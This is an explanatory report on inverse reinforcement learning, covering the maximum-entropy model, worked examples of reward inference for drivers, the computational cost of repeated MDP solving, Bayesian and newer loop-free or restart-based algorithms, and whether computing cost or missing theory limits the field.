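# Is inverse reinforcement learning held back by computing cost or by missing basic science?

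## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what could hold it back?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. The agent might be a taxi driver, a helicopter pilot or an animal. Its goals are expressed as a reward function, a rule that assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the agent values it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score well. IRL matters when nobody knows how to write the reward function down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats an example from earlier work, a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Most people can demonstrate either task, but few could write a reward function for it.

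Machine learning researchers have worked on IRL for more than 25 years, but organisations rarely deploy it. Some researchers attribute this to the computation it needs, others to gaps in the theory of what behaviour can reveal about goals. If computation is the obstacle, time and better chips will solve much of the problem, but they won't fill gaps in the theory.

### A driver as a Markov decision process

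Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made of states, actions, dynamics, rewards and a discount factor. For a driver crossing a city, the state is the stretch of road the driver is on, and the actions are the turns available at the next junction. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. On a road map these are nearly always 0 or 1, because each turn leads to one particular stretch of road. The reward for each stretch is a negative number that combines time, tolls, fuel and stress. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. At 0.9 per step, a delay ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same delay now.

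The driver's policy is the probability with which the driver takes each turn at each point. Write $r(s,a)$ for the reward of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ for the discount factor. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s_0$ is then the discounted sum of rewards it can expect to collect:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = E_\pi\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \beta\, r(s_1,a_1) + \beta^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \big]$$

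Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest value. In IRL, the reward function is unknown. The researcher has the states, the actions, usually the dynamics, and demonstrations (recorded behaviour), and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues did this in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), using GPS traces they collected from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as an MDP with more than 300,000 states, described each road segment by features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and the turns taken, and inferred how much the drivers disliked each feature. On 7,403 held-out trips, a model that predicted the fastest route matched 72% of the distance driven, while a model using the inferred reward matched 79%, so the drivers were evidently weighing something besides time.

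### Three origins

Three fields arrived at this problem separately. In control theory, Kalman (1964) set out in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* to find all the performance measures under which a fixed rule for steering a machine would be the best possible. He answered this fully for a narrow class of systems (linear, with quadratic losses and a single control variable). He looked for all the measures because there may be many, which has been a problem for the field ever since.

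In econometrics, this approach began with the economist John Rust's study of bus engine replacement. The course notes *Rust 1987* describe the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the Madison bus company. Each period, Zurcher had to decide whether to replace an engine or keep it running, and older engines cost more to maintain and broke down more often. Rust treated these decisions as the solution of an MDP and estimated the costs that would explain them. Economists call this structural estimation, or dynamic discrete choice.

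Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning under its present name in 1998. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng formulated it using Markov decision processes (MDPs) and gave three algorithms for it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, their paper, gives two purposes for the method, which are to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

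### The maximum-entropy model

Inferring rewards from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are linked, called the behavioural model. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation. Optimality means that the agent always takes the best action. It cannot explain a driver who takes one route on Monday and another on Tuesday in the same conditions, unless the two routes are exactly equally good.

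The maximum-entropy model (the last of AIhub's three) is more forgiving. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but not certain. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Its central formula is the softmax:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

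Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now, including everything likely to follow, and $\sigma$ sets how random the agent is. If a left turn is worth two minutes more than a right turn, the driver turns left 88% of the time when $\sigma$ is one minute and 62% of the time when it is four minutes. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the driver becomes optimal.

Two further equations define $Q$, where $p(s'\mid s,a)$ stands for the dynamics:

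$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$$

The logarithm in the second equation is a softened maximum. It counts every continuation from a state, whereas an ordinary maximum counts only the best one. Ziebart and colleagues show why this matters with an example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. Boltzmann rationality uses the ordinary maximum, so the two possible first turns have equal value and the drivers split evenly between them. The route with its own first turn gets 50% of the traffic and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, as one would expect of drivers with no reason to prefer any of them.

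The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the model. Many patterns of behaviour would reproduce the averages in the demonstrations, such as motorway miles or left turns per trip. They chose the pattern with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match those averages. The exponential form follows from solving this constrained problem, and the multipliers attached to the constraints are the reward weights. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this also gives a simple learning rule. If the model's simulated drivers cover 12 motorway miles per trip and the real ones cover 9, the algorithm lowers the weight on motorway miles and repeats the comparison.

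Rust had reached the same softmax from a different starting point. He assumed that people always choose what is best for them, but that the observer can't see everything they care about. If the hidden part has a particular distribution, their choices follow the formula above. So when a driver takes the road that looks worse, the formula fits equally well whether the driver had an unseen reason, as an economist would suspect, or the driver's policy is partly random, as many machine learning researchers would assume.

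The standard way of fitting the model uses two nested loops. The outer loop starts with a guess at the reward, compares the behaviour that reward implies with the demonstrations, and adjusts the reward. The inner loop computes the implied behaviour. It works backwards from the destination to find the value of every state, then forwards to count how often a driver with that reward would use each road. The inner loop must finish before each adjustment to the reward, and running it repeatedly takes most of the computing time.

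### Three uses of an inferred reward

People want inferred rewards for different reasons, and the reasons ask different things of the answer.

Imitation is the least demanding goal, because the machine only has to perform as well as the expert, and the reward is just a means to that end. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their method produces a policy that performs close to the expert's level, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the method may never recover that reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known application in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

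The second use is to predict what people will do when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had varied so little, past data could not show directly how buyers would respond to a cut. Economists therefore inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how people with the same preferences would behave under other tax rates. The Pittsburgh taxi test did not involve such a change, because the held-back trips ran over the same road network as the training trips. A good score on that test is therefore little evidence that the method could predict what drivers would do if the city closed a bridge.

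The third use is to learn what people want in order to act on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper, defines the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's as a two-player game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines both players' scores, but the robot is not given that function at the start. In this use, the inferred reward becomes the machine's goal, so any error in it carries over to what the machine pursues.

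### Telling the two barriers apart

Computing cost, as a barrier, is whatever more hardware or faster algorithms would remove. Missing basic science is whatever would remain with unlimited computation.

Suppose a transport authority wants to infer what drivers across a whole country care about. If the calculation would take a year, the obstacle is computing cost. But suppose it finishes instantly and returns two rewards that fit the data equally well. Under one, drivers avoid tunnels because of the toll, and under the other, because they dislike being underground. If every tunnel in the data charges a toll, neither a faster computer nor more recordings of the same kind would show which reward is right. Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that several rewards fit even unlimited data equally well. It may do no harm until the authority abolishes the toll and wants to predict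 traffic.

A wrong behavioural model is also a problem of basic science. If some drivers take a longer route out of habit, a method that assumes they are choosing well will infer that they prefer that route, and more computing time won't correct the mistake.

Two cases are less clear. The lack of a faster algorithm could be called missing science, since such algorithms often begin as theory. It counts here as computing cost because more hardware could provide the same speedup. The second case is sample complexity, the amount of data or interaction a method needs, as distinct from its computing time. A shortage of demonstrations could be fixed by collecting more of them but not by unlimited computing power, so it needs to be treated separately from a gap in theory.

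### Who holds which view

The clearest statement of the computing view appears in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2024). Barnes, Abueg and colleagues list robotics, cognitive science, video games, human motion and healthcare among the fields that have used IRL, and call scalability "a key challenge in all these applications", though they don't claim it is the only one. They explain that, with some exceptions, IRL algorithms must solve a whole reinforcement learning problem at every step of an outer loop. They acknowledge in a footnote that several rewards can produce the same trips, and say that methods add constraints to single out one answer, which may well be enough for a team that wants to suggest good routes.

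Metelli (2024), in *Recent Advancements in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues instead that missing theory holds IRL back. He considers the theory of ordinary reinforcement learning well understood, but writes that IRL suffers from "limited understanding, significantly constraining its applicability". He names ambiguity as the fundamental challenge, meaning that many different rewards can explain the expert's behaviour. The paper is a summary of a conference talk about his own theoretical papers. His judgement is informed, but he gives no example of a project that failed for this reason. He also wants more from IRL than a good route. He hopes it will explain the expert's decisions and produce a reward that still works in a different environment. This difference in aims may explain some of his disagreement with the Google team.

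Rawat and Rust name the identification problem and the "curse of dimensionality" as the key challenges. The curse is the explosive growth in the work of solving an MDP as one adds variables to describe its states. They sound more hopeful about the curse than about identification. They say nobody has proved that neural networks escape it, but the successes of deep reinforcement learning suggest that enough computing power will make many large problems solvable. They see no such trend for identification, because researchers have to impose strong assumptions from outside the data, and predictions about new conditions then depend on assumptions that are hard to verify. Arora and Doshi had already listed both difficulties in 2018, along with the sensitivity of the results to whatever prior knowledge the researcher builds in.

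The quality of the demonstrations may limit IRL more than computation or gaps in theory do. People are inconsistent, sensors are noisy, and recordings cover only some of the situations that matter. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of their taxi trips because they were too short, too noisy or circular. Support for this view comes mostly from experimental results like this one, and less from researchers who explicitly rank data above computation and theory.

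*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) reports that standard imitation methods "appear unable to learn" in a test with human demonstrations of Lunar Lander, a simple simulated landing task. The paper's own method clearly outperformed them using human demonstrations of the same task, so the recordings held usable information that the standard methods failed to use.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method that learns the link between behaviour and reward from labelled examples. In simulated robot-arm tasks it coped well with noise, even with only a single noisy demonstration. Its failures were still "largely data failures", but they arose because the labelled examples did not cover every situation a robot might encounter. In the situations they missed, the inferred reward was sometimes wrong in ways a robot could exploit. The method did substantially better when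 demonstrators made consistent mistakes than when their behaviour was merely noisy. A driver who reliably takes the worst road is a bad one to copy, but those choices still reveal a lot about which roads are good if the method accounts for the habit. The behavioural model has to describe that habit, so some problems that seem to come from bad data are really due to missing science.

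## Why does inferring a reward take so much computation?

Most of the computation in fitting the maximum-entropy model happens in the inner loop, which has to solve a whole MDP for every guess at the reward.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a commuter can take the motorway all the way to work, or take a side road to a village and continue on either the high street or a back lane. The current guess at the reward is −3 for the motorway, −2 for the side road, −1 for the high street and −2 for the back lane, with $\sigma = 1$ and no discounting. Of 100 recorded trips, 60 used the motorway, 30 the high street and 10 the back lane.

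The backward pass computes values, starting from the destination, which has value 0. At the village, the softened maximum of −1 and −2 is $\log(e^{-1}+e^{-2}) = -0.69$. Taking the side road is therefore worth −2.69 in total, against −3 for the motorway. The softmax turns these values into a 58% chance of taking the side road and 42% for the motorway.

The forward pass starts from home and computes expected visits. Of 100 simulated commuters, 42 take the motorway and 58 reach the village. Of those 58, 42 continue by the high street and 16 by the lane.

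The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. If $\theta$ stands for the reward weights, $\mu_D$ for the average feature counts in the demonstrations, $\mu_\theta$ for the model's expected counts and $\alpha$ for the step size, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\mu_D - \mu_\theta)$$

In this example, each road is its own feature. The motorway's gradient is 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18, so with a step size of 1 its reward rises from −3 to −2.82. The rewards of the other three roads fall because the model predicted too many commuters on them. Running both passes again gives the motorway 54% of the traffic, which is still short of 60%, so another update follows.

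The algorithm can't reuse the old probabilities because changing the reward of one road changes the value of every place from which a driver could reach it, which changes the choices made there and the traffic further on. Raising the reward for one bridge can change which turn is best several miles away. Using a neural network for the reward doesn't avoid this recomputation. The algorithm in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) still solves the MDP and computes expected visits in every update before passing the difference between observed and expected visits back through the network.

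The two passes already avoid a lot of computation. Calculating a route's probability directly would require adding up a term for every possible route, a sum known as the partition function. With three turns available at each of 30 junctions, there are about 200 trillion routes. The backward pass doesn't have to list them, because all routes through a junction share the same onward value. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) gave an exact version whose running time grows linearly with the length of the longest demonstration. They also showed that earlier published algorithms only approximated the expected visits when the dynamics were random, and that exact counts led to better rewards. But these methods have to visit every state. When there are too many states for that, the partition function is again the main computational challenge,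 according to *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### The cost of solving the MDP

In one sweep of the backward pass, the algorithm updates the value of every state. For each state it considers each action, and for each action it averages over every state that could come next. Rawat and Rust put this at about $|A||S|^2$ operations per sweep, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions.

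The commuter's network needs only one sweep, because no road loops back. In an MDP with no fixed end, the sweeps must continue until the values settle. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by the discount factor or less. With a discount factor of 0.99, reducing the error to a hundredth of its starting size can take $\ln 0.01 / \ln 0.99$, or about 460, sweeps.

Take a problem with 10,000 states and 10 actions, and suppose the reward needs 1,000 updates, each solved from scratch. The backward passes alone then cost

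$$\underbrace{10 \times 10{,}000^2}_{\text{one sweep}} \times \underbrace{460}_{\text{sweeps}} \times \underbrace{1{,}000}_{\text{updates}} \approx 5 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations}$$

The forward passes add only about a tenth more computation, because the policy is fixed by then and the algorithm can average over the actions once. With a million states, the algorithm needs 10,000 times more computation, and storing the dynamics alone would take $10^{13}$ numbers.

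These figures assume that every action could lead to any state, which isn't true in many problems. On a road map, each action leads to only one next state, so the average over next states has a single term and a sweep takes about $|A||S|$ operations. The table shows the difference for a machine that performs ten billion operations a second.

| States | Any state can follow | One state follows each action |
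|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, 13 hours | 5 × 10¹⁰ operations, 5 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, 15 years | 5 × 10¹² operations, 8 minutes |

This helps explain how Ziebart and colleagues could handle more than 300,000 road states in 2008. But the values depend on the destination. Values computed for trips to the airport can't be used for trips to the station, so the computation has to be repeated for each destination in the data.

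Policy iteration, another way to solve an MDP, replaces the hundreds of sweeps with a few steps, each of which solves $|S|$ linear equations in about $|S|^3$ operations. With 10,000 states, one step takes $10^{12}$ operations, about twice as many as all 460 sweeps together. Policy iteration takes less computation when the discount factor is very close to 1, as it would be if each time step in the MDP were a single day. At a discount factor of 0.9999, about 46,000 sweeps would be needed, while policy iteration would still need only a few steps.

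### The curse of dimensionality

Many problems don't come with a list of states. The state of a robot arm with seven joints, for example, consists of seven angles and seven speeds, all continuous. Dividing each of these 14 variables into ten levels gives $10^{14}$ states. In general, $N$ levels for each of $d$ variables give $N^d$ states. This exponential growth in $d$ is called the curse of dimensionality.

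A finer choice of grid can't remove it in general. Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 that the worst problems defeat every possible algorithm. As Rawat and Rust state the result, the number of operations needed to compute the values to within an error $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2d_s + d_c}$$

where $d_s$ is the number of continuous state variables and $d_c$ the number of continuous action variables. With three state variables and one action variable, halving the permitted error multiplies the work by $2^7$, or 128. For the robot arm, with 14 state variables and one motor for each of its seven joints, it multiplies the work by $2^{35}$, about 34 billion.

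This bound describes the worst case, and practical problems often have structure that makes them easier. For example, neural networks can represent some smooth value functions with relatively few parameters, though Rawat and Rust caution that finding the best parameters may have its own curse of dimensionality. The bound also covers solving only one MDP with a known reward, whereas IRL has to solve an MDP again each time it updates its reward estimate.

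### Why a distribution over rewards costs more

Bayesian IRL infers a probability distribution over rewards. It starts from a prior, which is how plausible each reward was before seeing the data, and reweights it by how well each reward predicts the demonstrations. The resulting distribution shows how much ambiguity remains, whereas a single best-fitting reward doesn't show how many others fit almost as well. Estimating the distribution takes more computation than finding one reward.

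Calculating the distribution exactly is intractable even in the simplest setting, according to *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), so researchers usually draw samples from it. The standard procedure, Markov chain Monte Carlo, changes the current reward slightly at random, solves the MDP for the changed reward, checks how well it predicts the demonstrations, and accepts or rejects the change. A rejected change takes as much computation as an accepted one. Successive samples are also so similar that many add little information. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) discarded the first 500 samples in its experiments and kept only every fifth one after that. Getting 1,000 usable samples this way requires solving the MDP 5,500 times.

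Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly computing time grows with the number of states by timing PolicyWalk, the original Bayesian method from 2007, on small grids. Each effective sample (roughly, one independent of the others) took 0.86 seconds with 9 states, 9 seconds with 36 and 246 seconds with 144, which is a 12-by-12 grid. At that size, 1,000 effective samples would take nearly three days.

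Two variants in the same test suggest where the time went. The first proposed better changes to the reward but still solved the MDP each time, and it took 18 seconds per effective sample on the largest grid. The other, the paper's own method, took 0.77 seconds. It guesses the values $Q$ and derives the reward from them, which is much cheaper than going from rewards to values:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

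Once $Q$ is known, this takes one subtraction for each state and action, with no inner loop. So inefficient sampling made PolicyWalk about 13 times slower, and repeated planning accounted for most of a further factor of 24.

More hardware gives only a limited speedup because each sample starts from the one before. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, inferred the rewards of a mixed group of experts from 20 short demonstrations on a 100-state grid. Their sampler ran 100 sweeps of planning every time it evaluated a reward, and 500 rounds of sampling took 134 seconds. Splitting the work among eight processes made it 4.8 times faster, but 16 processes were slower than eight. The sampler also became much worse at identifying which expert had produced each demonstration. The authors attribute this loss of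 accuracy to how they merged the processes' results and think they can fix it, so it may not be permanent.

Approximations can be far faster, but they may lose the accurate uncertainty estimates that make the Bayesian approach attractive. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fits a distribution of a simple, fixed shape. On standard control tasks, this took one to five minutes, while the 2024 sampling method took 2 to 19 hours. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) later tested the fast method on 100 random grids and found that its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. The paper's own approximation reached 90%, so a fast method can give accurate uncertainty estimates, at least on small grids.

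### Is IRL harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

IRL with known dynamics takes roughly the computing time needed to solve the MDP once, multiplied by the number of times it has to solve it, which was 1,000 in the example above. Snoswell and colleagues point out that the fitting problem is convex when the reward is a weighted sum of features, so an outer loop that keeps improving the weights won't get stuck at a poor answer. The exponential growth comes from the MDP, and ordinary reinforcement learning has it too.

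How much data IRL needs is a separate question, and one that theorists have only recently begun to answer. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that doesn't know the dynamics but can pick any state and action, see what happens next, and ask what the expert would do there. Its task is to recover every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. They proved that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to

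$$\frac{H^3 |S||A|}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + |S|\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the task, $\epsilon$ the permitted error in the rewards and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. Halving the error quadruples the number of queries, and doubling the length of the task multiplies it by eight. When there are many states, the number grows with $|S|^2|A|$, which is also the number of entries in a full table of the dynamics. Querying every state and action equally often comes within logarithmic factors of the bound, so a cleverer scheme could not do much better. A researcher who already knows the dynamics, as with a road map, avoids much of this cost.

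Few projects have an expert who will answer questions about any situation. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, studied more ordinary data, including a fixed set of recordings. They gave algorithms whose data needs and running time are both polynomial in the size of the MDP, and concluded that IRL is "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. For fixed recordings, the guarantee weakens when the data rarely cover the situations that matter. The size of the MDP includes its number of states, so a polynomial bound does little to show that the algorithms are practical for a robot arm with $10^{14}$ states.

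The data requirement looks much milder when the dynamics are known and the reward has only a few weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (May 2026) analysed a maximum-entropy method under those conditions in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measured how much worse the inferred reward predicts the expert's behaviour than the best reward of that form would. Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so cutting the bound to a tenth took 100 times as many demonstrations. The new bound, which holds even with infinitely many states, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so ten times as many are enough. They also proved a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, on the error in the weights themselves when the dynamics are deterministic and the behavioural model is correct.

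With random dynamics, there may be a trade-off between data and computing time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that fitting by maximum likelihood would make the best use of the demonstrations, but this makes the problem non-convex, and nobody knows whether it can be solved efficiently. Their own method stays convex but may need more demonstrations. Even for problems with a small, finite number of states, it is unknown whether any algorithm can make optimal use of data and still run fast enough. On a road map, where each turn leads to one place, the two methods are equivalent, so the trade-off disappears.

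## How much of the cost have newer algorithms removed?

Since 2016, researchers have found ways to solve the inner loop's MDP only partly, to make each solution easier to find, or to skip the inner loop altogether. Most of the speed-ups they report are 2- to 20-fold. Each method also has its own requirement, usually a simulator, more varied recordings or an extra assumption, and some of these are harder to get than computing power.

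### Partial solves and adversarial training

An early guess at the reward is usually poor, so computing the perfect policy for it achieves little. An algorithm can instead improve the policy a little, update the reward, and repeat. It can also estimate the partition function (the sum over all possible routes) from a sample of routes. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) is an early example of this approach with neural networks. If the sample misses the routes that a driver with that reward would favour, the estimate will be poor and the update can push the reward in the wrong direction.

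*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) points out that inferring a reward and then computing a policy from it is indirect and can be slow. Its algorithm, GAIL, learns the policy directly and does not produce a reward. In each iteration, according to the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021), the current policy produces some trajectories, and a second network, the discriminator, takes one gradient step towards distinguishing them from the expert's. The policy then takes a step towards behaviour that the discriminator would classify as the expert's.

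GAIL needs an environment or simulator in which the policy can act. It also produces little that can be reused, because once the policy matches the expert, an ideal discriminator gives all of their behavior the same score. Those scores are fine for imitation, but they don't show what the expert wanted. Adversarial IRL, a later variant, builds a reward into the discriminator to fix this.

Other methods keep the reward and shorten the loop. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 method that makes one policy improvement for each reward update and provably converges. The paper's own method instead solves the inner problem approximately, then calculates how the resulting policy would shift if the reward changed, so that each solution gives a better-informed update. Done directly, this calculation needs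 a matrix with an entry for every pair of policy parameters, or 100 million numbers for a policy with 10,000 parameters. A compressed version with 50 rows would need only 500,000. In tests on two small control problems, the method was competitive with the 2022 one.

### Learning action values directly

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues avoided the inner loop by guessing the action values $Q$ and deriving the reward from them by subtraction. *IQ-Learn* (2021) had already used this shortcut to avoid learning a separate reward and policy. For a fixed policy, rewards and $Q$ functions correspond one to one, and the softmax turns $Q$ into a policy. The algorithm can therefore adjust $Q$ alone until the resulting policy matches the demonstrations, then calculate the reward.

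In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) object that this mixes the dynamics into the answer. Since $Q$ includes everything likely to follow an action, a turn towards a bridge may have a high $Q$ only because the bridge is a quick way across the river. If the bridge closes, that $Q$ is wrong, even though the driver's preferences about time and tolls haven't changed. Subtracting the value of what follows should leave only the reward, but the algorithm has then used data and computation to learn an effect that it removes, and errors in the subtraction end up in the reward. Swamy and colleagues also doubt that such a method would give consistent rewards for recordings from places with different dynamics.

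Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, also work through $Q$, but they train each part only once:

1. A diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into expert-like actions in small steps, learns from the demonstrations. In the process it learns which way to nudge any action to make it more like the expert's.
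2. Under the maximum-entropy model, that direction also shows how $Q$ changes from one action to the next. A second network fits $Q$ to these slopes.
3. Slopes don't fix heights. Adding the same amount to every action's $Q$ in a state changes none of them, so another network has to choose an amount for each state. It favours amounts that keep the implied rewards small and give no value to states where the task is over.
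4. A final network learns the reward from the corrected values.

Chen and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand turning a pen. Their method trained in 0.4 to 1.9 hours, 1.7 to 3.2 times faster than the fastest competing method on each task. Its rewards also had the highest average correlation with the true rewards, at 0.77, compared with 0.66 for adversarial IRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn's low score is consistent with the objection, but the test didn't isolate the cause.

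The same timings show that a simpler loop isn't always faster. On the kitchen task, the 2022 single-loop method took 18.4 hours and IQ-Learn took 13.7, while adversarial IRL took 9.6. Every method was given the same number of steps, so these figures compare time per step and don't show whether a method needed fewer steps to find a good reward.

The loop-free method needs continuous actions, because discrete actions such as turning left and turning right have no slope between them. It also needs recordings of some reference behaviour, such as random actions, in the same environment. It needs plenty of demonstrations too, and its results got worse when Chen and colleagues gave it only half or a quarter as many. Anyone who wants a policy as well as a reward still has to solve the reinforcement learning problem once at the end.

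### Restarting where the expert has been

Swamy and colleagues keep the inner loop but make it easier. They consider a learner that doesn't know the dynamics and has to search for good behaviour by trial and error. They argue that imitating an expert should be easier than this search, yet IRL repeats the search many times.

They proved how bad it can get. With $H$ steps and $|A|$ actions as before, there are tasks in which standard IRL needs a number of interactions that grows at least in proportion to

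$$|A|^H$$

just to come within half the best possible value of the expert's performance. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a tree. At each step the learner goes left or right, and only the leftmost leaf has a reward. While the algorithm is still guessing, it may put a reward on some other leaf too, and the learner has to search the whole tree to find it. With 20 steps there are about a million leaves, and with 30 there are about a billion. Unlike routes on a road map, the paths in this tree never rejoin, so the learner can't save work by handling them together.

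The demonstrations already show where good behaviour leads, however. Swamy and colleagues therefore restart the learner in states that the expert visited. One of their algorithms works backwards. It puts the learner where the expert was just before the end and learns the last action, then moves one step earlier and learns the action before that, with the later choices fixed. A second algorithm picks a random moment from the demonstrations, tries a random action there, and lets the current policy finish the task. It uses the results to improve one policy for all steps. For both algorithms, the number of interactions needed in each iteration is at most of the order of

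$$\frac{H^3|A|^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted training error, $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure, and $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{F}|$ the numbers of candidate policies and rewards. Doubling the length of the task multiplies this by eight, whereas it squares $|A|^H$. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula.

But restarting brings back an old problem. In a task of 100 steps, one wrong action at the start might lose a point at every step. A policy that makes this mistake 10% of the time, and is otherwise perfect, loses 10 points on average. If training restarts at random moments, only one restart in 100 is at the beginning, so the average training error is 0.001, rather than the 0.1 it would be if every attempt began at the start. In general, with an average training error of $\bar\epsilon$ on a task of $H$ steps, the loss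 can be as large as $\bar\epsilon H^2$, and Swamy and colleagues proved that this bound is tight. In standard IRL, the loss grows only in proportion to $H$.

Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, also has a worst-case loss that grows with $H^2$, and it needs no simulator. Swamy and colleagues argue that restarts are still better in many practical cases, because the learner finds out what its own later choices will do. Suppose an expert always drives in the middle of three lanes, and only the bottom lane is dangerous. If the learner tends to drift down a lane at the second step, it will usually end up in the dangerous lane after copying the expert's first action. A learner that simulates the rest of the drive will discover that it should move up a lane first.

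Their practical method, FILTER, mixes the two kinds of training. It restarts the learner in an expert state with some probability, often one half, and otherwise starts it in the normal way. Its loss is at most the smaller of the two bounds, each calculated from the training error on the corresponding kind of start. They could prove little beyond this, because good performance on a mixture of starts doesn't guarantee good performance on either kind.

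In the experiments, each learner received 25 demonstrations of three simulated walking or running tasks, and larger sets of recordings for two mazes. In the walking and running tasks, the simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, because behavioural cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. FILTER found strong policies in significantly fewer interactions than a much-improved version of GAIL on four of the five tasks. Restarting half the time worked best for walking and running, while restarting every time worked best in the mazes, where exploring is harder.

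FILTER needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Its results directly show a saving in the number of interactions (sample complexity), not in computing time, although each interaction in a simulator takes some computation.

A later result suggests that no algorithm can avoid the trade-off in general. Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* (2024) that without further assumptions, no efficient IRL algorithm can learn a policy that competes with the expert's in the worst case. They also showed that efficient algorithms avoid compounding errors when the set of candidate policies meets a certain condition.

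### Using the demonstrations without restarts

Wu and colleagues explain that restarts are impractical outside simulators because, for example, a robot learning to backflip can't start from the middle of one. Two follow-ups to the work on restarts get information from the demonstrations in other ways.

*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) makes two small changes to the inner loop. It adds the expert's recordings to the stored experience from which the learner trains, so the learner doesn't have to find good states by itself. It also changes how the learner estimates the value of the next state. Normally the learner bases this estimate on its own policy, which is poor early in training, so it undervalues good states. For states in the recordings, the new method also takes into account what the expert did next.

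They counted the training iterations needed to reach 70% of the expert's performance with four simulated robots. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the count fell from 126 to 7, a factor of 18. For the other three, it fell by factors of 2.1 to 3.4. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, adding the recordings alone only cut the count from 245 to 234, and nearly all the gain came from the better valuations. In one case, the changes failed when combined with a different IRL algorithm on the Walker2d robot. The learner got better at the objective that the algorithm was optimising, but its actual performance did not improve.

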